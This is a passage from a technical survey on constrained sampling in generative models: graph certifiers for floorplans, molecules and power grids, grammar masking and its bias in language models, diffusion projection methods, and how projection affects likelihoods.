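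A more expressive network, which has twice as many parameters and can tell such pairs apart, doesn't solve the problem on its own. Without the status, it satisfied rare requests in 11.2% of draws, compared with 10.5% for the standard network. Adding the status raised the rate to 46.7% for the standard network and 50.3% for the larger one. Most of the gain comes from the list of possible states. The standard network reached 40.9% with only that list and 12.5% with only the met and dead marks.

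### Results on rare requests

The floorplan tests use 73,581 plans from two public collections, ResPlan and MagicPlan. The requests include a bedroom with a door to its own bathroom, no door between a bedroom and the kitchen, and a kitchen reachable from the living room without crossing a bedroom. Every plan must also meet four general rules, including connectivity and planarity. Singh and colleagues count a request list as rare if fewer than 5% of the training plans with the same rooms satisfy it. Of the 584 rare cases, 97 are impossible, so no method can satisfy more than 83.4% of them.

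For the rare cases, the table shows the share of draws that satisfied every constraint and the bias. It also shows the share of draws in which the certifier gave up, measured across all possible cases, and the average time on one processor core.

| Certifier | Status given to network | Success, rare cases | Bias, rare cases | Gave up, all cases | Seconds per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 10.5% | – | 0% | 0.011 |
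| None | Yes | 46.7% | – | 0% | 0.15 |
| Filter, up to 64 draws | No | 73.2% | None | 3.2% | 0.063 |
| Filter, up to 64 draws | Yes | 82.2% | None | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| Repair | No | 83.3% | +0.74 | 0% | 0.051 |
| Repair | Yes | 83.3% | +0.17 | 0% | 0.17 |
| Guard | No | 79.9% | +0.52 | 2.8% | 0.22 |
| Guard | Yes | 79.8% | +0.13 | 3.2% | 0.34 |

Without a certifier, the status raised success from 10.5% to 46.7%, although the result ranged from 38% to 56% across three training runs. With repair or the guard, success barely changed, but the bias fell to about a quarter of its previous size. Repair also changed fewer pairs per graph, with the average falling from 0.70 to 0.38.

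Computing the status takes time. On rare requests that can be satisfied, the status reduced the filter's draws per plan from 17.6 to 3.3, but across the cases sampled for timing, filtering still took five times as long as with the plain network. For a user who cares mainly about time, the plain network with a higher limit on draws may be the better choice. Singh and colleagues fixed the limit at 64 for both networks, so their comparison doesn't show whether it is.

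The guard has no clear advantage over the other certifiers in this test. Repair succeeds more often and is faster, and filtering preserves the distribution. But the guard is easy to add to existing step-by-step generators. It raised the success rate of GraphRNN, a 2018 model that builds graphs one node at a time, from 2.4% to 80.3%. With a generator that always picks the most likely option, it gave up on 65% of draws.

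Singh and colleagues also trained ConStruct on the floorplans and gave it the requests as inputs. It succeeded in 6.0% of draws in the rare cases. ConStruct's projector can enforce planarity, bans and maximum counts, but not connectivity or the required bathroom door. Its plans almost never had a forbidden door, but only 59% of those that needed the bathroom door had it. NSPSG used the same ConStruct networks but replaced the neural projector with the solver, which ran in the last 25 of 500 steps. It reached the ceiling of 83.4%. NSPSG took 5.83 seconds per graph, compared with 5.79 for ConStruct alone.

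NSPSG's plans were less realistic than those of some other certified methods on one measure, which compares the number of connections per room in generated and real plans. Singh and colleagues used only cases where at least 5% of the training plans satisfy the requests. The mismatch was 23.2 for NSPSG and 11.0 for their own network with status and repair, compared with 0.1 for real training plans. Singh and colleagues attribute NSPSG's larger mismatch to how rarely ConStruct's plans satisfy the requests, which leaves the solver more to change. DiGress, an unconstrained diffusion model, scored 10.6 after repair.

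A second list of requests, which Singh and colleagues fixed before any evaluation, was harder for the guard. In its rare cases, repair succeeded in about 94% of draws, the guard in 65% to 67% and the filter in 10% to 25%. On ResPlan, where no training plan satisfies these requests, repair succeeded in 93% of draws. The guard gave up on 41% to 44% there because the requests combine into dead ends that can't be detected from each request's status alone. But repair had to change about two pairs per graph on this list, so its plans departed further from what the network had learned.

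All these guarantees cover only the room graph, and the program that draws the floorplan can still lose a door.

### Molecules and power grids

A solver can also assemble a graph from parts. *Neural Proposals, Symbolic Guarantees* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes NSGGM, a system in which a network proposes a list of molecular fragments, such as rings and short chains, and suggests how to attach them. An SMT solver then decides which atoms of different fragments to merge. Its hard conditions cover the number of bonds per atom, connectivity and any logical rule the user adds, such as "if this group is present, that one must be absent". The solver treats the network's suggestions as soft conditions and follows them where it can.

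Geng and colleagues tested 13 such rules. NSGGM succeeded in 96% to 100% of attempts on the nine rules that some training molecules satisfy, and in 64% to 86% on the four that none satisfy. On those four, two neural generators found no valid molecule in a million attempts per rule. These generators normally start from training molecules that satisfy the rule, so rules without examples are especially hard for them. When NSGGM fails, the solver can often prove that the proposed fragments don't fit together under the rule. The proof covers only those fragments, so a new proposal may succeed.

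Without user rules, the solver took a median of 15 milliseconds per molecule. The network's suggestions are still needed to produce realistic molecules. In a test without the connectivity condition, removing the suggestions about which fragments to join lowered a score for similarity to real molecules from 86.1 to 49.2 out of 100.

*Constrained Graph Diffusion for Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Di Vito, Guven and colleagues, 2026) avoids a discrete solver during sampling. One task is to decide which lines of a power grid to switch on and how much each generator should produce. The diffusion model represents each on-or-off decision as a number between 0 and 1. At every step, it projects its prediction onto a continuous version of the rules and uses the result to steer the next step. It rounds the numbers only at the end, and a standard numerical solver then sets the generators' output.

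As in PRODIGY, rounding can break a rule. Di Vito and colleagues guarantee a valid result only if rounding always gives a valid set of lines and every such set leaves a solvable problem for the generators. Power grids don't satisfy the second condition, because the lines can connect every customer to a generator and still leave the power-flow equations without a solution. With a repair step specific to the problem, none of the 1,000 test cases on each of three grids failed, though the true failure rate on any one grid could still be up to about 0.3%.

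Projecting only once at the end also avoided failures, but on the largest grid its costs were 0.41% above the reference solution, compared with 0.20% for projection at every step. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, took 684 seconds to find an equally good solution on this grid, 543 times as long as the diffusion method's 1.26 seconds. On the smallest grid, the diffusion method was only 9.4 times faster, and with a simpler linear model of the power flow it was four times slower than Gurobi.

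## Text and other sequences: masking invalid tokens

A language model that writes from left to right can use the same kind of check as the floorplan generator. Before each token, a program finds the tokens that still allow a valid completion, and the sampler chooses only among those. For structured data formats such as JSON, this check can be exact and fast.

### Masking as a projection

A schema lists the fields an output must contain and their types. Suppose a schema requires one field, "age", that holds a whole number. The model has written `{"age": 4` and gives the next token a probability of 0.5 for the digit 2, 0.3 for the closing bracket and 0.2 for the word "years". The digit and the bracket can both lead to valid output, but "years" can't. The sampler sets the probability of "years" to zero and divides the other two by their sum, 0.8, so the digit gets 0.625 and the bracket 0.375.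 Researchers call this masking or constrained decoding.

Masking is a projection if the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures distance. The divergence of a distribution r from the model's distribution p is

KL(r‖p) = Σ r(x)·log(r(x)/p(x))

Write Z for the total probability of the allowed tokens and q for the masked distribution, which is p(x)/Z on those tokens. For any r that uses only allowed tokens,

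KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) − log Z

The last term is the same for every r, and KL(r‖q) is zero when r = q and positive otherwise. So q is the closest distribution to p that uses only allowed tokens. In the example, KL(q‖p) = −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22.

The same argument applied to complete outputs shows that the constrained distribution is the KL projection of the model's distribution over whole texts. But projecting one token at a time generally gives a different distribution.

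### From a grammar to a fast mask

A grammar is a set of rules that generates exactly the valid strings. For example, a JSON value can be a number, a string, a list of values or an object with named values. An incremental parser reads the output so far and tracks what may come next. If the format limits nesting depth, the parser has finitely many states, and a program can list the allowed tokens for each one in advance. With unlimited nesting, the parser has to track every open bracket, so the number of possible states has no limit.

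The model's tokens also don't match the grammar's symbols. A grammar uses units such as numbers, quotation marks and brackets, while one token can contain part of a unit or several units. A token made of a quotation mark, a closing bracket and a comma ends a string, closes an object and continues a list, so it is valid only where the grammar allows all three in that order. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, report that because of this mismatch, existing methods either take more than a second per token to compute the mask or need more than 30 minutes to prepare a lookup table for each grammar. Their algorithm prepares the table about 18 times faster and computes masks as quickly as the best earlier methods. Faster preparation matters most when the grammar changes with each request, as it does in some program-writing tasks.

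With an exact parser for a grammar like JSON's, the sampler never reaches a dead end. It can still hit a length limit before the model closes its brackets, which leaves the output invalid.

Rules that go beyond the grammar are harder to check in advance. For example, a query in the database language SQL names its columns before its tables. In the SQL tests in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025), the grammar therefore ensures only that each column exists in some table, not that it belongs to the tables the query later uses.

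### How masking distorts the distribution

Suppose a model writes two tokens, each "a" or "b", and only "aa" and "ba" are valid. The first token is "a" with probability 0.9 and "b" with probability 0.1. The second token is "a" with probability 0.01 if the first was "a", and 0.9 if the first was "b".

| Output | Model's probability | Constrained distribution | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
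| ba | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 91% | 10% |

At the first token, the mask allows both letters because each has a valid completion, so the sampler picks "a" 90% of the time. The second token must then also be "a", regardless of the model's probabilities. The mask depends only on whether a valid completion exists, so it doesn't account for the model writing this one just 1% of the time. Singh and colleagues' guard for room graphs distorts the distribution for the same reason.

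Masking can also distort the output of real models. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked the language model Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. When they used masking to enforce a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit binary strings starting with 1, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1, because the model often began with 0 and could then only produce 00000.

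*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works through the same grammar with a model that assigns equal probability to all 17 valid strings. Masking returns 00000 half the time instead of one time in 17.

*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that the distortion persists in production systems that use speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. Speculative decoding normally preserves the larger model's distribution, but with a grammar it reproduces the masked distribution instead of the constrained one. This matters when the output frequencies must be right, such as when estimating a model's confidence in each of several possible database queries.

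### Learning the chance of a valid ending

To sample correctly from left to right, the sampler has to multiply each token's probability by c, the chance that the model would produce a valid output if it continued from that token without constraints. In the example, c is 0.01 after a and 0.9 after b, so the products are 0.009 and 0.09, which normalize to the correct shares of 9% and 91%. The validity gradient does the same job for continuous data. Computing c exactly is usually infeasible because the network's probabilities at each step depend on all the previous tokens.

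Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, learns c from its own samples:

1. Start with c = 1 for every prefix that has a valid completion, which is the same as masking.
2. Draw an output using the current values of c.
3. Go back along that output from the end. At each prefix, set c to the sum, over all possible next tokens, of the token's probability times its own c, with c = 0 for forbidden tokens.
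4. Draw the next output with the updated values.

If the first draw is "aa", the algorithm sets c after a to 0.01. The weights for the next draw are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for a and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for b, so a has a probability of about 8%. Once the algorithm has also drawn "ba", it has both true values and samples exactly. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them as the number of samples grows.

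On realistic problems, convergence can be slow. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems with a seven-billion-parameter model. They compared each method's average output probability with the model's own and summed the squared differences. ASAp reduced the total from 2.26 to 1.24 on 15 string-manipulation problems and from 1.85 to 0.80 on 15 problems about bit operations. On six sentence-parsing problems, the total rose from 0.11 to 0.16.

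ASAp had a mixed effect on correctness. On one string problem, it produced the right program in 1,588 of 2,000 samples, compared with 12 for masking. On another, masking was correct 363 times and ASAp 69 times, partly because masking happened to favour the most likely output. On the string problems that both methods solved, ASAp's samples were correct 73% less often than masking's. ASAp improves its estimates only along prefixes it has drawn, so they improve little for long outputs that rarely begin the same way.

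Some simple grammars allow an exact calculation. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* does this with dynamic programming for finite sets of strings, regular expressions and balanced brackets. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples by making a long series of random changes.

### Weighting several outputs

The sampler can also keep the mask and correct for it afterwards. At each step, it records Z, the share of the model's probability that falls on allowed tokens, and multiplies these shares together to give the output a weight. In the example, "aa" has a weight of 1 × 0.01 and "ba" a weight of 1 × 0.9. If ten masked runs produce nine copies of "aa" and one of "ba", the total weights are 0.09 and 0.9, so drawing one of the ten in proportion to weight returns "aa" about 9% of the time. The weights also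 help estimate the likelihood of constrained outputs.

Sequential Monte Carlo uses the weights while the model is still generating text. Loula and colleagues keep a group of partial outputs, called particles, and repeatedly extend each one by one token under the mask and update its weight. They then redraw the group in proportion to the weights, which tends to copy promising particles and drop poor ones. To limit needless copying, they redraw only when a few particles hold most of the weight. Their method builds on *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023), which describes its framework as needing about as much computation as beam search, a standard method that also extends several candidates at once.

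The weights can include checks that take too long to run on every possible next token. For instance, Loula and colleagues run partly written Python programs on a test case and check whether an SQL query's columns belong to its tables. The table shows their results with ten particles. The scores are accuracies, except for molecules, where they measure how much a molecule resembles a drug.

| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Python code | Text to SQL |
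|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Mask and weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with extra checks | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

Most of the improvement comes from the extra checks and the redrawing, not from correcting the mask's bias. On planning goals, the check simulated a known correct plan and tested whether the result matched the model's proposed goal. Users don't normally have the correct plan, so the rise from 0.086 to 0.419 probably overstates what they would gain. The checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but using ten particles also means generating ten times as much text.

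A small group of particles can miss the right answer altogether. In the two-letter example, all ten particles start with "a" in about 35% of runs, and then no weighting can recover "ba". Redrawing after the first token doesn't help, because the weights are still equal at that point.

### Whether a required format improves the answers

Many companies that sell access to language models offer masking or something similar under the name "structured outputs". The user supplies a schema, and the provider promises that a completed response will match it. The promise doesn't cover responses cut off at the length limit or the accuracy of the values. If a schema requires a date and the source document has none, the model may have to invent one.

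Loula and colleagues' results suggest that masking often improves answers, since it raised the average score on all three tasks where they used a grammar, even without correcting the bias. They didn't use a grammar for Python because the model already wrote grammatical code. Correcting the bias gave modest gains where it helped, and they suggest that the bias is milder in tasks like these than in ordinary prose. On text-to-SQL, though, the correction added slightly more (0.038) than the mask (0.028).

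The evidence that masking can harm answers comes from cases where the grammar forbids what the model was likely to write, such as the binary strings and the string problem with 12 correct samples out of 2,000. There, the mask forces the model to produce text to which it assigns very low probability. A mask is most useful when the model would otherwise answer correctly but occasionally makes a syntax error. A user can reduce the risk by describing the format in the prompt, so that the model's likely outputs are mostly valid already, and by letting the model reason in free text before the constrained part begins.

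Training can also adapt the model to the format. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning without example answers. A frozen copy of a language model scores each output on how likely it is given the input, and on how likely the input is given the output. Each score, used alone, rewards a different kind of useless output. Across three tasks and three model sizes, the trained models scored 9.8 points higher on average than the original models when both picked the most likely allowed token at every step. On two of the tasks, they also matched or beat importance weighting and sequential Monte Carlo, which generated ten times as much text. The result shows how much quality plain masking can miss, but the trained model's samples no longer follow the original model's constrained distribution.

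### Projecting a whole text at once

A diffusion language model starts with a sequence of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order. At every step it has a table of probabilities for all positions, so a sampler can apply a rule to the whole text, such as a limit on toxicity. *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (CDD) projects this table after each step. It looks for the table y that is closest to the model's table x, subject to the rule that the text made of the most likely token at each position is valid:

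minimise KL(x‖y) such that the most likely text under y is in C

This projection differs from masking in two ways. The model's table is the first argument of the divergence, and invalid tokens may keep some probability as long as they aren't the most likely. If the model gives an invalid token 0.7 and a valid one 0.3, masking moves all the probability to the valid token, while this projection stops once the two are equally likely, at about 0.5 each.

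Gradient methods can't solve the problem directly, because a small change in the probabilities usually leaves the most likely text the same. CDD therefore replaces the choice of the most likely token with the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation. It takes the logarithm of each token's probability, adds random noise, divides by a small temperature and turns the results back into probabilities. Without the noise, a temperature of 0.1 turns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.98 and 0.02, which is close to choosing one token but still changes smoothly with the original probabilities.

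The projector then uses the augmented Lagrangian method. With V for the amount by which the smoothed text exceeds the limit, it adjusts y by gradient steps to reduce

KL(x‖y) + λ·V + (μ/2)·V²

It raises λ and μ between rounds of steps, with μ capped, until the text made of the most likely tokens meets the limit.

CDD had no violations in any of its reported experiments, but in the toxicity test this means only that a classifier scored every text within the limit. The classifier was trained on labelled comments, and the projector used the same kind of score to remove violations. The plain diffusion model exceeded the strictest limit in 32.1% of texts. The text was still poor with CDD. A separate language model rated its coherence at about 20 out of 100, the same as without CDD, compared with 57 for Llama 3.2, an ordinary language model about nine times as large.

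In molecule generation, CDD capped a score for how hard a compound is to make. The projector used a model trained to approximate this score, and no valid molecule exceeded the cap when checked with the original scoring program. But at the strictest cap, only 353 of CDD's molecules were chemically valid, compared with 895 for the plain model. A second test required molecules that were absent from the training data. For this constraint, CDD replaced the gradient steps with a search that tried token swaps in order of how much each reduced the probability, until it found an unseen molecule. CDD produced 511 valid new molecules, compared with 345 for the plain model.

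The letter-counting test is less informative because a separate program counted the letters and the projector made the correct number the most likely token. The drop from 54.5% wrong answers to none therefore reflects the program's ability to count. A test on word positions is more useful, with requests such as a sentence whose third-to-last word is "mankind". The plain model failed 97.5% of the time and CDD never did, while the coherence score rose from 34.8 to 65.1.

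CDD's running time varies greatly between texts. With the strictest toxicity limit, the median was 9.7 seconds, about twice the plain model's, but the mean was 401 seconds, 87 times the plain model's. Three quarters of the texts took under 12 seconds, so the slowest quarter must have averaged more than 25 minutes.

Rejection sampling would probably be much faster here. If 32.1% of texts fail regardless of the prompt, it needs about 1.5 draws per text, or roughly seven seconds. It would lose this advantage only if some prompts led to toxic text almost every time.

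### Steering towards a target without an inner loop

Many rules set a target for a total, such as "at least ten words about the sea". Tomasi, Moor and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, give each token j a contribution bⱼ to the total and multiply its probability by a factor before renormalising:

new probability of j ∝ p(j)·exp(λ·bⱼ)

With λ = 3, the probability of a sea word with a contribution of 1 rises from 0.01 to 0.17 if the other tokens contribute nothing. Among all distributions with the same average contribution, the reweighted one is closest to the model's in KL divergence. As λ grows without limit, only the tokens with the highest contribution keep any probability, so masking is the limiting case.

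The method adjusts the multiplier λ as it generates the text. If a 256-token story needs ten sea words, it should have five after 128 tokens. If it has only two, the shortfall is three, and at a step size of 2 the method sets λ to e⁶, or about 400, times its starting value. λ falls again as the story catches up, whereas a fixed bias keeps favoring sea words even after the story has reached its target.

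Tomasi and colleagues compared their method with CDD and a fixed bias. Within each task, every method used the same diffusion model. The table shows the share of outputs that met the target or, for playlists, the share of generated tracks in the requested subgenre. The molecules had to reach a weight of 350.

| Method | Stories | Molecules | Playlists | Time relative to plain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
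| Plain model | 0.5% | 29.4% | 1.1% | 1.00 |
| Fixed bias | 81.9% | 41.4% | 1.7% | 1.03 |
| CDD | 38.0% | 42.2% | 9.2% | 7.28 |
| Primal-dual guidance | 92.1% | 48.5% | 9.3% | 1.03 |

Guidance helps most on stories. Rejection sampling would need about 200 draws per valid story with the plain model and 1.1 with guidance. For molecules the saving is small, from 3.4 draws to 2.1.

CDD scored 38% on stories, far below the perfect scores in its own experiments. The tasks and models differ, and CDD's success depends on how long its inner loop is allowed to run.

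Primal-dual guidance doesn't guarantee that any single output is valid, because its theorem bounds only the expected violation. Tomasi and colleagues suggest adding rejection sampling or a final check when a rule is strict. The method also suits only rules that can be written as a sum over tokens. In the models they tested, a filled position never changes, so an early mistake is permanent.

### Grammars for diffusion language models

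Tomasi and colleagues point out that a grammar mask for an ordinary language model relies on the model writing from left to right, so it doesn't carry over directly to a diffusion model. With a diffusion model, the parser has to check whether all the remaining blanks, which may be anywhere in the text, can be filled in a way that fits the grammar. For a grammar like JSON's and a fixed length, dynamic programming can check this exactly, but the computation grows roughly with the cube of the length.

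Filling several blanks at once can also produce an invalid text, even when each token is allowed on its own. Suppose the only valid texts are "()" and "[]" and both positions are blank. Either opening bracket is possible in the first position and either closing bracket in the second, so two independent draws can produce "(]". The sampler has to fill the blanks one at a time and update the mask after each, just as ConStruct tests proposed edges one by one. This keeps every finished text valid, but the extra checks take up some of the time that a diffusion model saves by working in parallel.

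## What happens to the likelihood

Researchers can use likelihood to compare models on examples the models were not trained on. The model that gives these examples the highest average log-likelihood fits their distribution best. Papers on images usually report bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of values in an image, so lower is better. An uncompressed colour value takes 8 bits, so a model that scores 2.68 could in principle compress images to about a third of their size.

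Likelihoods also help to detect outliers. If a model has learned from the readings of a healthy machine, a new reading with a very low likelihood may signal a fault. A high likelihood is weaker evidence that an output is normal, since diffusion models assign higher likelihoods to blurry pictures than to their own ordinary samples. A third use is reweighting. If a sampler produces some output twice as often as it should, a user can count each copy as half, but this requires knowing the sampler's probability for that output.

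Projection makes this probability hard to compute for graphs, and for continuous data it can leave no ordinary density at all.

### One step of the graph sampler

Diffusion models use the ELBO in place of the likelihood. For a finished graph G₀ it has the form

log p(G₀) ≥ average of [ log p(G_T) + Σₜ log( p(Gₜ₋₁ | Gₜ) / q(Gₜ | Gₜ₋₁) ) ]

The average is over the noisy versions G₁, …, G_T that the forward process q makes from G₀, so the calculation needs the probability p(Gₜ₋₁ | Gₜ) of every reverse step. In an ordinary graph diffusion model, the sampler draws every node and every pair of nodes independently, so this probability is a product with one factor for each. A graph with 64 nodes has 2,016 pairs, so the product is easy to compute.

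ConStruct's projector makes these decisions depend on each other, because it inserts the proposed edges in random order and rejects any that break the rule. Suppose again that the graph has nodes A to D and edges AB and BC, and that cycles are banned. The network proposes CD with probability 0.6 and AD with probability 0.3, and never proposes BD. It may also propose AC, but the projector always rejects that edge, so its probability doesn't matter.

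The network proposes CD without AD with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, AD without CD with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and both with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Adding both edges would close a cycle, so the projector keeps whichever it tries first, and half of the 0.18 goes to each. The sampler therefore adds CD with probability 0.51, AD with probability 0.21, and neither with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

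These numbers can't come from multiplying the probabilities of separate decisions. If the sampler added CD and AD independently with probabilities 0.51 and 0.21, both would appear in 11% of steps, but they never appear together. Madeira and colleagues say that the projector therefore makes the ELBO intractable but keeps graphs valid throughout sampling.

The exact probability of a step is a sum over every set of edges that the network could have proposed and the projector could have reduced to the same result. If the projector could have rejected k edges, there are 2ᵏ such sets, each weighted by the share of insertion orders that lead to the result. In the example, k is 1. But when a new edge joins two 32-node halves of a 64-node tree, the network could also have proposed any of the 1,023 other edges between the halves, which makes 2¹⁰²³ sets.

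Steps that add only one edge allow a shortcut. A random insertion order is equivalent to giving each proposed edge a random arrival time between 0 and 1. If CD arrives at time u, it is added unless AD has arrived earlier, which has probability 0.3u. The average of 1 − 0.3u is 0.85, and 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51. Each additional edge that could block CD adds another factor of the same kind inside the average. A step that adds several edges needs a separate calculation for every possible arrival order, which means 24 orders for four edges and 3.6 million for ten. Since ConStruct adds about one edge every six steps on planar graphs, most of its steps would be manageable.

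Fixing the order removes the difficulty altogether. In the version of ConStruct that always tries the likeliest edges first, whose graphs were about as good, the network's probabilities settle the order before the sampler draws anything. A program can therefore go through the pairs in order and multiply one factor for each:

- p if the step added the edge
- 1 − p if the step left the edge out although the rule allowed it at that point
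- 1 if the rule had already excluded the edge

| Step adds | Network's proposals | After projection, random order | After projection, likeliest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD only | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| AD only | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Neither | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed-order version should therefore have a computable ELBO, but it requires extra checks on edges that the network never proposed. This is an inference from the algorithm, and Madeira and colleagues do not report it.

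### A loose bound that survives

In the table, projection never makes a valid step less likely. The same holds for every edge-deletion invariant rule, though this is again an inference and not a claim from the paper. If the network proposes exactly the edges that lead to some valid graph, every partial graph along the way is that graph with some edges missing, so it is also valid. The projector therefore returns the proposal unchanged. Any other proposals that it trims to the same graph can only add to that graph's probability.

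ConStruct's noise only deletes edges, so the noisy versions of a valid graph are also valid. Every step probability in the ELBO is therefore at least as high with the projector as without it. This means the unprojected model's ELBO, which is easy to compute, can't exceed the projected model's ELBO, which is itself a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Researchers can report the unprojected ELBO as a loose lower bound on ConStruct's log-likelihood.

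On average, the projector adds little to the looseness of the bound. Without it, 42.4% of the graphs from the same network and noise were planar. The constrained distribution gives every planar graph 1/0.424 times its probability under the model, which adds 1.24 bits to its log-likelihood. No distribution has a higher average log-likelihood on samples from the constrained distribution than the constrained distribution itself, so the projected sampler can gain at most 1.24 bits per graph on average over those samples. For trees, 85.6% of the unprojected graphs had no cycles, and the limit is 0.22 bits. Individual graphs can gain more, and the average over real test graphs may differ. Rejection sampling gains 1.24 bits on every planar graph, so its bound is the ordinary ELBO plus 1.24 bits.

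The argument also covers solvers that repair a finished graph with the fewest edits, because they leave valid graphs unchanged. The exact probability of a repaired graph is much harder to find, because many different draws can end in the same repaired graph. A home with ten rooms has 45 pairs of rooms with five possible states each, or about 3 × 10³¹ possible draws. Singh and colleagues state that users can't reweight repaired graphs.

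### Spikes and thin surfaces

Projecting continuous data maps many points to the same point. For a standard normal distribution with the constraint x ≥ 1, projecting once at the end of sampling gives the point x = 1 a probability of 0.84, so the density there is infinite. Above 1, the density is the same as the unconstrained model's, so the constraint does not increase the likelihood of valid test examples there.

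Reweighting such samples towards the constrained distribution is possible but pointless, because it keeps only the samples that rejection sampling would have kept. Every sample at 1 gets a weight of zero, since the constrained distribution has a finite density there, and all the others get equal weights.

In higher dimensions, even the finite parts are hard to compute. Clipping an image leaves some pixels exactly at their limits. The density of the clipped image is the integral of the model's density over all the values those pixels could have had before clipping. With 500 clipped pixels, this is an integral over 500 dimensions.

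An equality such as x₁ + x₂ = 1 puts all samples on a line, which has no area, but the samples can still have a density per unit of length. If two independent standard normal variables are projected onto this line, the density at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.40 per unit of length. The unprojected model's density there is 0.12 per unit of area. Comparing these densities is meaningless because their units differ. Switching from metres to centimetres, for example, divides the density on the line by 100 and the density on the plane by 10,000.

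Projecting after every step, as PDM does, also makes the ELBO minus infinity. Ordinary Gaussian noise often moves valid examples outside the valid set. The sampler never leaves that set, so it gives those states a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. ConStruct avoids this only because its noise keeps valid examples inside the set.

Some projections leave a usable density. *Riemannian Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2025) uses a scheme from Monte Carlo sampling on surfaces. The noise moves a point only along the surface's tangent, and the projection then returns it to the surface at right angles to that tangent. The noise has as many dimensions as the surface, so each reachable point comes from a single noise value, and a change of variables gives its density.

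Suppose the surface is a circle of radius 1, the current point is (1, 0), and the noise is vertical with a standard deviation of 0.5. A draw of 0.5 moves the point to (1, 0.5), and the projection shifts it sideways to (0.87, 0.5), which is 30° around the circle. The normal density for this draw is 0.48. Multiplying by cos 30° converts it from a density over height to a density over angle, 0.42 per radian. Draws larger than 1 in either direction have no projection onto the circle, so we divide by 0.954, the probability of a smaller draw, to get 0.44.

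If every step has a density, a model on a surface can have an ELBO again. The scheme works only for constraints that are smooth equations, and it needs a solver to find the projection. The model's likelihood can be compared only with the likelihoods of other models on the same surface.

### Reflected diffusion and its flow

Reflected diffusion, whose noise bounces off the boundary, keeps both a bound and an exact likelihood. Lou and Ermon obtain the bound by extending Girsanov's theorem, which compares how likely two random processes with different drifts are to follow the same path. If both processes bounce off the same boundary, the boundary terms cancel, and the KL divergence between them is

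½ ∫ E‖f₁ − f₂‖² / g² dt

where f₁ and f₂ are the drifts and g is the strength of the noise. For the true and the learned reverse process, the drifts differ by g² times the error in the score, so the divergence is the training loss with a particular weighting. Training therefore already maximises a bound on the likelihood.

In 2023, this bound was 2.68 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 3.74 on ImageNet32, a set of photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. The best model in Lou and Ermon's comparison reached 2.65 and 3.72 with a learned noise schedule, and 2.70 on CIFAR-10 without one. The 0.03 gap on CIFAR-10 is about 92 bits per image. Lou and Ermon trained differently for their likelihood and image-quality experiments, so the model that scored 2.68 is not the one that produced their best images.

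The equivalent deterministic flow gives the exact likelihood. It moves each point with the velocity

v = f − ½g²·score

and the density along a path changes only because neighbouring paths spread apart or draw together. The noise turns the data into a uniform distribution on the unit cube, which has a density of 1, so

log p(x) = ∫ div v dt

along the path from the data point x to the noise. Here div v, the divergence, is the rate at which a small volume around the path expands. Lou and Ermon note that exact values are usually better than the bound, but they reported the bound to match the earlier model. An exact value would describe only the images that the flow itself generates. The flow and the bouncing sampler have the same distribution if the score is exact, but a learned score is not.

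*Reflected Diffusions, No-Flux Continuity Equations and Confined Lagrangian Flows in Bounded Domains* (Cont, 2026) gives conditions under which this flow is well defined. If the boundary and the drift are smooth enough, the flow stays inside the set and has the same densities as the reflected process from any positive time onwards, whatever the data. The result covers the two standard noise processes of diffusion models, with and without drift.

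The theorem doesn't directly cover images, because their pixel values lie in a cube, which has edges and corners. For noise without drift, which Lou and Ermon use, we can get around this by filling all of space with mirror images of the cube. The bouncing process then becomes ordinary noise on a repeating pattern with no boundary. The density of this process is smooth at every positive time and symmetric about each face, so the exact flow never crosses a face.

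The flow can't always start from time zero. Cont gives the example of reflected noise on the interval from −2 to 2, with data spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x = 1.5, where there are no data, the velocity is about 0.25/t, which becomes infinite as t approaches zero. A path that started there at time zero would have to jump to the wall, so no such path exists. This problem doesn't arise for paths that start between −1 and 1.

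This matters for detecting outliers. The true density at 1.5 is zero. Starting at δ = 0.01 instead gives a log density of about −16, and δ = 0.001 gives −129. Both values mark the point as an outlier, but their size mostly depends on the choice of δ.

The log-barrier process of Fishman and colleagues, whose noise shrinks near the boundary, has a similar flow. Their formulas imply that its velocity is −½ times the score times the square of the local noise size. On the interval from 0 to 1, this square is 0.125 at the midpoint and about 0.0001 at x = 0.01, so the flow nearly stops before it reaches the boundary, even if the learned score is somewhat wrong there. In several dimensions, computing the likelihood requires the divergence of a velocity that contains an inverse matrix.

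### Mirror maps

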